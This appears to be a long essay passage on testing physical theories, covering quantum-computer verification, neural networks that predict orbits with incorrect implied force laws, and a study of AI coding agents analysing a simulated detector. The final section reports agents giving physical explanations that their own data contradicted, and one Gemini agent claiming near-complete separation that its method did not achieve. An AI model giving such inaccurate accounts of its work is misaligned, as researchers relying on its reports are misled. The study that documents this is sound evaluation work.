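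In that version the checker does all the computing. In a more elaborate protocol, the device applies the gates to encoded qubits without access to the code. The checker has to assume that quantum mechanics is correct for her few qubits, where experiments support it, and can then test whether it also holds for hundreds.

Aharonov and Vazirani left open whether a checker with no qubits at all could do the same. Urmila Mahadev showed in 2018 that she can, if a certain code is secure. A simpler test from the same year, by Mahadev and four colleagues, shows the main idea:

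1. The checker sends the device a function that gives each output for exactly two inputs. The function is easy to compute, but finding both inputs for an output requires a secret key that only she has.
2. The device applies the function to a superposition of all inputs, measures the output and reports it. This leaves it with a superposition of the two matching inputs, say 0101 and 0110.
3. The checker asks one of two questions at random. She may ask for an input, in which case the device measures its qubits and returns either 0101 or 0110. Or she may ask for a different kind of measurement, which gives a string with an even number of 1s in the positions where the two inputs differ. Here those are the last two, so the string must end in 00 or 11.

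A quantum device can answer either question but not both, because the first measurement destroys the superposition. But one could copy a classical program's memory after step 2, ask it one question, restore the copy and ask the other. If the program answered both reliably, its two answers together would reveal a combination of facts about the two inputs that cryptographers believe no fast classical program can find.

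Mahadev's full protocol uses similar functions to verify any quantum computation. The device prepares a state that records every step of the computation, and commits to it before answering questions. The checker needs only two kinds of measurement on the qubits of this state. She hides which kind she has chosen, so the device can't prepare a different state for each kind.

The proof assumes that even a quantum computer cannot quickly solve large systems of linear equations with small random errors added. It also assumes that a cheating device obeys quantum mechanics, so a device that used unknown physics to solve those equations might pass. Hangleiter estimates that cryptographic tests of this kind need about as many qubits and gates as factoring, so experimenters have mostly used less demanding tests.

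### Scoring a random circuit

In 2019 a team at Google ran *random circuit sampling* on a chip with 53 superconducting qubits. They chose a sequence of gates (a *circuit*) partly at random, ran it many times and recorded the string of zeros and ones from each run. The task has almost no practical use. The team chose it because it is hard for classical computers and relatively easy for a noisy quantum one. They scored the outputs with

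F = 2ⁿ × (mean computed probability of the observed outputs) − 1

The probabilities come from a classical simulation of a perfect device. A perfect device produces the likelier strings more often, which raises the mean. Take an invented circuit of two qubits whose four possible outputs have probabilities 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0:

| Device | Mean probability of its outputs | F |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1/2 | 1 |
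| Outputs strings at random | 1/4 | 0 |
| Perfect in one run out of ten, random in the rest | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| Always outputs the likeliest string | 2/3 | 1.67 |

For large random circuits, a perfect device scores about 1. A single error usually makes the output nearly random, so the score of an honest but noisy device is roughly the fraction of its runs that had no errors. Google's largest circuits had 430 two-qubit gates with an error rate of about 0.6%, 1,113 single-qubit gates at about 0.16%, and 53 final measurements at about 4%. Multiplying the chances of success gives a probability between 0.1% and 0.2% that a run has no errors, and Google's team predicted 0.2%. At a score of 0.002, it takes about 250,000 outputs for the signal to equal the statistical noise, and over six million for it to be five times the noise.

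### Extrapolating to the full circuit

The formula requires the computed probability of each observed output, and in 2019 nobody could compute these for the hardest circuits. So the team scored easier ones, some with fewer qubits. In others they left out some or all of the gates connecting two halves of the chip, so that a classical computer could simulate the halves almost separately. They also ran complete 53-qubit circuits with fewer layers of gates, in an order that made simulation easier. Where they could score both complete and simplified circuits, the results agreed with each other and with the score predicted from the error rates. They assumed this agreement would also hold for the hardest circuits.

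Hangleiter compares the extrapolations to several lines that cross at the same point. For all of them to be wrong, something would have to fail exactly where the circuits became too hard to simulate. This is a good argument against ordinary faults in the chip, since there is no reason for these to appear at the limit of classical computing. It is weaker evidence for quantum mechanics itself, because the test is supposed to reveal the effects of complexity, and the simplified circuits leave some of that complexity out.

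Researchers were later able to check the extrapolated score for the 2019 experiment by computing the score with new simulation methods. The two values agree within the error bars.

In *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite*, the computer scientist Aaronson had explained in 2017 that such experiments should use about 50 qubits, so that simulating them would be possible but take far more computing resources than running the device. IBM researchers had just simulated a 49-qubit circuit with 4.5 terabytes of memory, about a thousandth of the memory needed to store every amplitude at eight bytes each. Some readers thought this simulation made Google's planned experiment pointless. Aaronson replied that the experiment needed such simulations, because nobody knew another way to check the results.

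Google estimated in 2019 that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its quantum computer's 200-second run. Two years later, programmers using classical computers reproduced samples of the same quality, and they can now do it in minutes. When Hangleiter informally polled researchers, fewer than half thought that a quantum computer had yet outperformed classical ones, which he attributes largely to that early simulation. Better simulation does help test quantum mechanics, though, because it lets physicists compare larger experiments with the theory's predictions.

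The comparison still lags behind the experiments. A classical program that only has to match a score of 0.2% can take shortcuts, but scoring a device requires accurate probabilities however noisy the device is. A 56-qubit experiment by the University of Science and Technology of China in 2021 can probably be simulated. According to Hangleiter, nobody has simulated the later experiments, including those with 70 and 83 superconducting qubits and those by the company Quantinuum with 56 and 98 trapped ions. The Quantinuum team also used a check that needs no simulation, in which they ran a circuit forwards and then in reverse and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state.

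### High scores without a faithful device

The last row of the table shows that a device can get a high score without producing the right mixture of strings. Finding the most likely string is very hard for a large circuit, but researchers have found easier methods, called *spoofing*. A spoofing program adds strong noise at a few chosen places, which breaks the circuit into pieces small enough to simulate. The outputs still resemble the correct ones enough to raise the score, even though the overall state is almost entirely wrong.

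This works because the score tracks *fidelity*, the overlap between the device's actual state and the correct one, only when noise is weak. Suppose each of n qubits suffers an error with probability ε in each of d layers of gates. The fidelity then falls as e^(−εnd). If ε is below a threshold proportional to 1/n, the score falls at the same rate. Above the threshold, the score falls only as e^(−κd), where κ does not depend on the number of qubits, so the score can stay far above the fidelity in a large device.

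The best known spoofing programs have a κ of 0.4 to 0.5 for circuits like Google's, while the experiments had an εn of 0.2 to 0.4. At the midpoints of these ranges, with 20 layers, a spoofing program would score about 0.012% and a device about 0.25%. But the ranges meet at 0.4, and better spoofing programs may appear, so the score is good evidence that a device is faithful only if its noise is measured separately. Google's 2019 experiment was right at the threshold, and its later one was well below it.

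The task is also hard to define correctly. Hangleiter's first definition required outputs that match some state with reasonably high fidelity. But for any correct state of this kind, there is another with about 79% fidelity to it whose outputs are completely random, so coin flips would have passed. He says he became aware of this through language models that he used for feedback on his draft. His revised definition requires a fixed state that could be measured in other ways chosen afterwards. In one recent experiment, the measurement was actually chosen only after the state had been prepared.

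### Kalai's objections

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has long doubted that quantum computers can outperform classical ones. One of his objections is about noise. In a comment on Aaronson's 2017 post, he let X be the number of qubits people can control without error correction and Y the number needed for good error correction. If X is 20 and Y is 100, he wrote, "you are in big trouble". He suggested there may be mathematical reasons why X is considerably smaller than Y.

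The 2019 experiment is evidence that X is at least around 50, if its score is right. Kalai and the statisticians Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham later questioned the data behind the score, arguing that the measured scores matched the predictions from individual error rates suspiciously well. They asked for more of the calibration data and also found that the outputs did not follow Google's noise model closely.

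Errors in the individual rates should largely cancel if they are independent. If each of the 430 two-qubit error rates were wrong by 20%, their total would be wrong by only about 1%. The errors would not cancel if the calibration shifted all the rates in the same direction, so it was reasonable to ask for the calibration data. A better reply is to point to later evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Google's calibration. Others have repeated this kind of experiment on different machines, including ion traps whose hardware has little in common with Google's, and the 2019 score has now been computed directly.

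Other critics point out that if the error rate per gate stays fixed while random circuits grow, a classical computer can eventually simulate the noisy results. Hangleiter accepts the mathematics but thinks this is the wrong comparison, because engineers have been lowering error rates as they add qubits. So the dispute is partly about whether they can keep doing so. Kalai expects them to run into a physical limit, and the only way to find out is to build better machines.

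### Checks in 2025 and 2026

Two perfect quantum computers sampling the same large circuit would almost never produce the same string. King, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified version of the quantum OTOC^(2) problem*, therefore recommend computing a single number. Another quantum computer could then repeat the calculation, or physicists could compare the number with a measurement on a natural system. King, Kothari and colleagues regard an answer that a classical computer can check, as in factoring, as the gold standard, but current quantum computers cannot provide one for problems this hard.

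Google published its experiment of this kind, Quantum Echoes, in October 2025. In outline, the device runs a random circuit, disturbs some qubits far from the one to be measured, and runs the circuit backwards. It then applies a gate to the qubit to be measured, repeats the whole sequence, and measures that qubit. The average result is 1 if the disturbance has not reached the measured qubit, and close to 0 if it has spread thoroughly. In between, the value varies from circuit to circuit, and a classical computer struggles to calculate those variations.

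The largest runs used 65 qubits and 23 layers of two-qubit gates. Quantum Benchmark Zoo's *Quantum echoes* reports that 50 circuits took about four days and would take an estimated 100 years or more on a classical computer. The results are noisy, and Google's estimated signal-to-noise ratio of 2 to 3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 to 0.94 between the measured and correct values. The team called its circuits a "toy model", according to Nature Asia (2025), though it expects the method to work on real physical systems. In September 2026, Hangleiter still described confirmation by a second quantum computer as a future step.

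Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, found a fast classical method for a simpler version of the problem, in which the qubits are arranged in a line. The method exploits chaos, which people had often treated as an obstacle to simulation. In a chaotic circuit, most of the complicated contributions to the answer cancel out, and what remains follows a limited number of simple patterns. The method can track these patterns for a line of qubits, and it reproduced the correct values more accurately than Google's device did, though the two were tested on different circuits. Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, where the number of patterns grows much faster. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists for the grid. If someone finds one, Google will lose its claim to have outperformed classical computers,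 but physicists will be able to check Google's results against quantum mechanics.

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago took a different approach, designing circuits whose correct states have known properties. The device can check for errors by measuring these properties during the computation without disturbing it, since an error usually changes one of them. According to IT-Online's *Researchers achieve quantum advantage* (2026), the team ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, with error rates ten times lower than those of the physical qubits. The team could also put a statistical lower bound on the fidelity. Kalai had called high-quality encoded qubits the major line to cross, so this result bears on his objection too, although detecting errors is less demanding than correcting them continually in a long computation.

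Hangleiter describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that others soon simulated its circuits classically. The experimenters then changed the circuits slightly to defeat that simulation. He also points out that outputs that pass such built-in checks are easy to make up, so the checks are convincing only if one trusts the experimenters to have made the measurements they report.

To test an untrusted device, the checker could hide a secret in the circuit, for example by making one output string much more likely than the rest. A quantum computer would produce that string often, while someone faking the output with a classical computer would have to find it among 2ⁿ possibilities. Researchers have proposed several such schemes, but others have found ways to extract the secret from the circuit's description in the best-known ones. No scheme yet needs as few quantum resources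 as random circuits while also letting a classical computer check the output quickly.

### Is this a test of the theory or of the device?

These experiments arguably test only the equipment. When a quantum computer gets a low score, engineers look for a faulty gate rather than doubt quantum mechanics. Aharonov and Vazirani accept that a failed check could mean either that someone prepared the system incorrectly or that the theory is false.

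The objection holds for some of the checks. If two quantum computers agree on a Quantum Echoes value, this is evidence that both work as built. But if quantum mechanics were slightly wrong for large entangled systems, both machines would follow the true law of nature and would still agree. To test the theory, people need to compare the result with a value computed from the theory by other means, or check a property that the result must have if the theory is correct.

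Random circuits with computed scores do test the theory in this sense. If quantum mechanics failed for large systems, scores might fall faster than the error rates of the individual gates predict. A shortfall on one chip would suggest that the chip was bad. If the same shortfall appeared in superconducting chips and ion traps at similar levels of complexity, and engineers could find no cause, there would be reason to doubt the theory. Hangleiter reports no such deviation so far. But at a score of 0.2% almost all the output is noise, and a small failure of the theory could easily go unnoticed. The ion-trap experiments, with scores around 10%, are better able to reveal one.

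A rival theory would help, as it did when physicists chose pulsars to test scalarization. Aharonov and Vazirani call it a very difficult question whether any reasonable alternative to quantum mechanics agrees with existing quantum experiments but is easy to compute for large systems. Without such a theory, nobody can say which circuit would best distinguish quantum mechanics from its rival, or how strongly a good score favours quantum mechanics.

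Some of the tests also assume part of what they may seem to test. The three-qubit protocol assumes that the general mathematical framework of quantum mechanics describes the whole device, so it can reveal that a large system has lost its quantum behaviour, but it is not designed to detect a failure of the framework itself. Factoring does not have this limitation, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying, whatever theory they believe. The only remaining doubt would be whether the device had used a fast classical method that nobody else knows.

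## Neural networks that predict motion with unfamiliar variables or wrong force laws

A trained neural network produces predictions almost instantly, but people cannot easily tell from its millions of internal numbers what law those predictions follow. Unlike an AI agent, it gives no reasons in words. A network that predicts well may have a correct description in unfamiliar terms, or a wrong one that works on the data. Researchers have looked for both in networks that predict the motion of pendulums and planets, where they already know the physics.

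### Counting the variables in a video

Physicists describe a moving system with *state variables*, the smallest set of quantities whose current values determine its future motion. A pendulum has two, the angle of its arm and the rate at which that angle changes. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, has four.

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and others at Columbia University tried to find such variables from video alone. They trained a network to take two consecutive frames and predict the next two. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, one for each of three colours at 128 × 128 points, but the network had to pass everything through a much narrower layer, of 64 numbers in one version. Narrowing this layer directly to two or four numbers made the predictions break down.

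They counted the variables geometrically instead. Each pair of frames produces 64 numbers, which mark a point in a 64-dimensional space. If the system has only d state variables, these points should lie on a d-dimensional surface. The number of points within a small distance r of any one of them then grows as r^d, so doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2 on a line, by 4 on an ordinary surface, and by 16 when d is 4. After estimating d, the team used a second network to compress the 64 numbers into d numbers and rebuild the original 64 from them. Those d numbers are the learned variables.

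Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that the estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7, which Lipson's team thought close enough to 4. The nearest whole number is 5, but the team rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. People supplied this fact about mechanics, which is true of pendulums but need not hold for other systems. In a thick fluid, for example, friction can be so strong that the positions of the blobs determine their velocities.

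The program gave 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, where nobody knows the right number. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) later compared two methods, one based on the Columbia team's, and both gave lower estimates. They gave about 5 for a lava lamp, but 8.0 and 10.4 for a fire. The two methods can also disagree when the right number is known. For an elastic double pendulum, which needs 6 variables, they gave 6.0 and 4.5.

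### The same number, different variables

Each time the Columbia team restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables, but different ones. For the double pendulum, two of the four seemed to loosely follow the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and combinations of known quantities, and found no good match.

Different variables can be equally correct. Suppose one run describes a pendulum by its angle θ and its speed of rotation ω, in suitable units, and another describes it by u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω. Although u and v are not textbook quantities, they contain the same information, since θ = (u + v)/2 and ω = (u − v)/2. Any smooth, reversible change of variables leaves their number the same. So if every run had found a correct description, we would expect the variables to differ between runs but their number to stay the same, as the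 team saw.

But getting the same number each time doesn't show that the runs were correct. They all used the same videos and the same way of counting, so they could share an error, as Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert did. A program can return 24 for a fire every time while another method returns 8. The count also describes the video rather than the fire. A clip that repeated exactly would need only one variable, the position in the clip, however complicated the flames were.

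Translating the learned variables into known quantities gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the usual variables from the learned ones, using 30% of the labelled data. For the double pendulum, it recovered both angles with errors of about 10 degrees, and the two speeds of rotation with errors of about 90 and 130 degrees per second. The errors were larger when the calculation started from the same number of variables taken from a simpler statistical summary of the first network. The learned variables therefore contained much of the information in the usual ones, though errors of 10 degrees are too large to show that the two sets are equivalent.

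Some of the variables' strangeness came from the training method. According to *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), such variables are highly disorganised unless the training includes constraints that make them smooth. The variables in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* change continuously and closely resemble the ones people use, while the earlier method's variables jump during a single video.

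Chen and colleagues also found that average error per pixel, a common measure of accuracy, can mislead. After several steps, some of the predicted videos faded to a plain background with no pendulum. These blank frames had a smaller error than a clear picture with the arms slightly out of place, so judging by this error alone would favor the network whose pendulum had disappeared.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

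In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has learned Newton's mechanics. They used a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict a planet's next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

The team trained it on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, whose average distances from the star ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' small pull on each other. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the rest. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the next bin.

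On solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from always predicting the planet's last position. The network would therefore have passed a correspondence check that compared only positions.

### The force laws it implied

To see whether the network had learned more than positions, the team *fine-tuned* it, which means training an existing network a little further on a new task. The task was to give the gravitational force on the planet, which under Newton's law is

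F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team first supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on simulated systems with one star and one planet, and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its force predictions. Such a program tries many combinations of simple operations and favours those that are short and accurate. The team ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies:

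| Sample | Formula for the network's force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance at all. Those three always vary by less than a factor of two, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun weakens the force by a factor of almost 20,000.

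Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This may read too much into the formulas. The same fine-tuned network produced all five sets of predictions, and if no short formula fits its outputs well, the search could easily settle on a different poor formula each time. In a control experiment, the search did recover Newton's law in all five samples from the outputs of a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

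A second objection is that a planet's orbit does not reveal its mass when the planet is much lighter than its star. A light planet and a heavy one can then follow the same orbit, because a planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion. The forces on them still differ, so even Newton could not have calculated the force from the orbit alone. To reduce this problem, the team included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/e^r, which leaves out one of the masses and has the wrong dependence on distance. Between distances of 10 and 20, this force falls by a factor of about 22,000, while Newton's falls by a factor of 4.

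Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the task to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems, without being told that the values were forces. Most results were poor. In the team's published example, multiplying a known value by the square of the planet's distance always gives about 0.0212, so a short calculation would have solved the task. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

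### Measuring inductive bias

Force is only one quantity, so the team also devised a more general test of a network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalize from a few examples in some ways rather than others. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should treat two moments as alike if the masses, relative positions and relative velocities are alike.

The team made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a different simple function of those quantities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' outputs for pairs of new inputs, x and x′:

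I(x, x′) = −(average over the copies of [output(x) − output(x′)]²)

They calculated the same number for an *oracle*, a predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities. The measure of inductive bias is the network's average I over all pairs for which the oracle's I lies in a given range. If the network generalized from the examples as the oracle does, the two values would agree in every range. Instead, the network gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states.

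The same approach gave a puzzling result for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on game records predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time. The team used two scores, on which 1 is perfect. The first measures whether a network treats different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, and the second measures whether it distinguishes different boards. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, and an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when the team fine-tuned both to predict which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. From training on moves, the network had evidently learned something about the board that these scores did not measure.

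The Othello errors also suggest that such networks learn only as much as their original task requires. When the team fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often gave a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Predicting orbits may not require everything in Newton's theory either.

### Ellipses or forces

Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, without using forces. An accurate network might contain Kepler's description rather than Newton's. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for Kepler's description.

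They first examined the network from the 2025 study with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, with weights chosen to match a known quantity as closely as possible. That network gives each bin its own set of numbers, which start out random, so neighbouring bins initially have nothing in common. After training, the probe recovered the positions of the bins with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

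Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. But the network predicted positions far more accurately than such a map would allow, so it must have held the information in a form the probe could not read. Liu and colleagues accept that the network could encode the map nonlinearly.

They then trained new networks that took coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. With random noise added to the training inputs, the networks learned to correct such errors and predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

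This did not produce an accurate representation of force in a network that could use 100 past positions. The shape of the ellipse was there instead. Force appeared only when the team limited the network to the last two positions:

| Positions the network can use | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's equation of motion suggests why. For a short time step Δt, a planet at position **r** from a star of mass M moves according to

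next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − (Δt)² × GM**r**/r³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term adds the effect of the force. A network given only two positions can improve on the straight line by calculating the last term, while one given 100 positions can fit the whole curve and continue it.

This only partly answers the question the 2025 study raised. In Liu and colleagues' simulations every star had the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier data the stars' masses varied, and a network would need a third position to detect how strongly a particular star bends the path, so limiting it to two would not have solved that problem.

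The networks with more positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have discarded the one that represents forces. Both descriptions are correct for a single planet, since Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's law. When planets pull on each other noticeably, physicists can add the second planet's force to Newton's description, but Kepler's ellipse cannot account for it. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

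### Reading out a quantity and changing it

A network could therefore predict motion accurately using scrambled but largely correct variables, ellipses, or forces, or even when the forces it implied made no sense. The researchers distinguished these cases by testing the networks on quantities other than the ones they had learned to predict, and both of the methods they used have weaknesses.

Fine-tuning can fail even when a network contains a correct description. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites studies suggesting that fine-tuning may add only a thin wrapper to what a network has already learned. If so, the orbit network's poor force predictions are good evidence that it did not represent force in a usable form. They are weaker evidence against other correct descriptions, because a network that fits ellipses might fail the same test. *From Observation to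 Insight* (2026) takes the orbit study as evidence that such networks often fail to learn real mechanisms, not just that they are hard to interpret. That conclusion is fair for force, but Liu and colleagues' results show that a network can lack the mechanism and still represent the geometry accurately.

A linear probe can find only the quantities someone tests for, and finding a quantity does not show how the network uses it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that a successful probe is compatible with two quite different representations. A probe can recover a quantity accurately even when much of the network's internal activity varies in other ways. An R² of 0.999 for force therefore does not prove that the network calculates its predictions from force.

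Researchers can test this by changing the network's internal numbers and checking how its predictions change. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer that learned to predict the motion of oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. Its internal numbers seemed to encode the *matrix exponential*, a standard tool for calculating an oscillator's later motion from its present state. When the researchers altered this encoding, the predictions shifted in the direction the formula implied. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but someone still had to guess the formula first.

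*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), a newer study of orbits, gives every network the same kind of new output layer and 25 true forces per orbit, then scores it on 424 others. It also tests whether the predicted orbits conserve angular momentum, which a force directed towards the star cannot change. Further tests vary the star's mass and the number of bodies to check whether a network's rule still works when conditions change.

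### Networks with forces built in

Earlier systems had recovered Newton's law by starting with more of the right structure. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) uses a network in which each body receives a message from every other body and combines the messages. The messages correspond to forces, and combining them corresponds to adding forces, so researchers know where in the network to look for a force law.

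*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a neural network to predict the motion of the Sun, the planets and their large moons, using 30 years of data. It then searched for a formula that matched the part of the network that calculates the force between two bodies. The resulting formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also recovered the masses of the bodies.

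As Vafa and colleagues point out, that network already had Newton's laws of motion built in. It had to find the right force, while their transformer would have had to discover that forces were useful. Building in structure works well when the structure is correct, but for an unknown theory people would have to guess the structure, and a wrong guess could exclude the right answer, as Einstein's assumption of flat space did in 1912–13.

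### Theories that include their own limits

None of these networks indicates where its predictions stop being reliable. *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2018) includes such limits in its definition of a theory, which combines a function that predicts what happens next with a classifier that estimates whether the function applies to the present situation.

They tested it on simulated "mystery worlds", in which a ball moves through regions with different laws, such as gravity in one and a magnetic field in another. The system receives only the ball's successive positions and has to find both the laws and the boundaries between the regions.

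It trains several theories at once and scores them at each point by the harmonic mean of their errors, which depends mostly on the smallest error. If two theories have errors of 0.01 and 1, the harmonic mean is 0.0198. Halving the larger error lowers the mean by 1%, while halving the smaller one lowers it by almost half. Each theory therefore improves most where it is already the best, and the classifiers learn which theory is best at each point.

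The system then simplifies each theory if this reduces the total number of bits needed to describe the theory and its errors. In one region it had learned coefficients such as −0.99999994 and 1.99999999, which it replaced with −1 and 2. The law for the horizontal position became

xₜ₊₂ = 2xₜ₊₁ − xₜ + 0.010882

This describes constant acceleration. The simplification shortened the theory in that region from 212.7 bits to 55.6, and its predictions became slightly more accurate.

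Wu and Tegmark counted a world as solved only if the system found every whole number and fraction in its laws exactly, and other constants to within 0.0001. The system solved 37 of 40 worlds, while an ordinary network of similar size solved none. In the typical world it assigned every point to the correct region, although these figures leave out small areas near the boundaries. On a double pendulum moving through two electric fields, it solved no case exactly and predicted the motion about as accurately as the ordinary network. It still assigned 91% of points to the correct field in the typical case, compared with 77% for the ordinary network.

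The stated limits are useful, but they come from data on both sides of each boundary. The classifier divides its confidence among the theories the system already has, so it would assign one of them even to conditions unlike any in the data. The system can add a new theory when more than 5% of the points in a region fit badly, but by then the old theory has already failed there. With data on slow-moving bodies alone, the system would not have limited Newton's mechanics to low speeds. Special relativity does give such a limit, because it predicts the size of the error in Newton's mechanics at any speed, including untested speeds.

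## AI agents that reach a right result by wrong physics

Unlike the transformer that predicted orbits, an AI agent can explain in words why its result should hold, and people can compare this explanation with the agent's own data. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, did this for coding agents that analysed a simulated particle detector. Several reached results that their data supported but explained them with physics that the same data contradicted, a pattern Eulig calls "correct answer, wrong mechanism".

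### Telling muons from electrons by timing

The detector is a single light sensor frozen into glacial ice. A charged particle that moves through ice faster than light does emits Cherenkov light at an angle of about 42 degrees to its path. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of this light can be used to tell a muon from an electron.

The simulated muons travel in a straight line, and only a short stretch of the track sends its light directly at the sensor. Photons from that stretch arrive almost together. A few photons arrive later, some delayed by scattering in the ice and others emitted by electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron starts a cascade of secondary particles within a few metres, and their light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

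Muon events therefore start more sharply. A simple way to measure this is

early share = photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first / all photons in the event

When the particle passes 10 metres from the sensor, the early share averages about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. It is still clearly higher for muons at 17 and 20 metres. At 25 metres only about four photons arrive per event, and the 50 events in each simulation run are too few to show the difference reliably. Eulig treats the early share as one sound quantity and accepts that there may be others.

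The standard deviation of the arrival times is a plausible alternative that works less well. It is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres, and 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

### Four prompts and a rule for judging

Eulig gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, five times with each of four prompts:

- The open prompt contained the research question and practical instructions, with no hint about which quantity to use.
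- The five-step prompt added compulsory steps, including one in which the agent had to write down what could be wrong with its conclusions.
- The third prompt supplied the formula for the early share and the physics behind it, to show whether agents could do the task at all.
- The misleading prompt included a false statement that electrons would have the larger early share.

He also ran each prompt once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

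An episode counted as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's method reproduced its claimed result when Eulig re-ran it on the agent's own data, but the agent's explanation either contradicted that data or was presented as general when only one or two distances supported it. One Gemini agent gave an unsupported explanation, but its episode did not count because its method did not reproduce its result, an error that ordinary checking would catch. The agent reported almost complete separation of muon and electron events at 10 metres, but its method could tell a random muon event from a random electron event only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

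| Prompt | Claude agents that found a sound timing quantity | Claude agents with a wrong mechanism | Gemini agents with a wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula supplied | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The pattern appeared in 4 of the 20 Claude episodes and 3 of the 8 Gemini episodes. None of the five Claude agents with the open prompt found a timing quantity that held across the range of distances, but all five that received the formula used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres.

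The Claude result for the five-step prompt is less encouraging than it looks. Four of those five agents gave up on timing and counted photons or combined several measurements statistically. They gave no wrong explanation because they did not explain their final choice. All five had calculated some version of the early share, but four of them tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or longer. The difference is clearest between 0.5 and 2 nanoseconds, so those four saw little separation and wrongly dropped the idea.

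### Right at 10 metres for the wrong reason

Three of the agents with the open prompt independently made the same mistake. They realised that early light matters, but they measured the share of photons that arrive in the first 20 to 25% of the time between each event's first and last photon. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents took this difference to mean that an electron's compact cascade produces a sharper burst of early light. At 25 metres, however, both shares were 0.51.

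The explanation is backwards, because muons have the sharper start. The agents' quantity mostly reflects how many photons arrive. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. With more photons, it is more likely that one arrives very late and stretches the event's duration, so that nearly all the others fall into the first quarter of that time.

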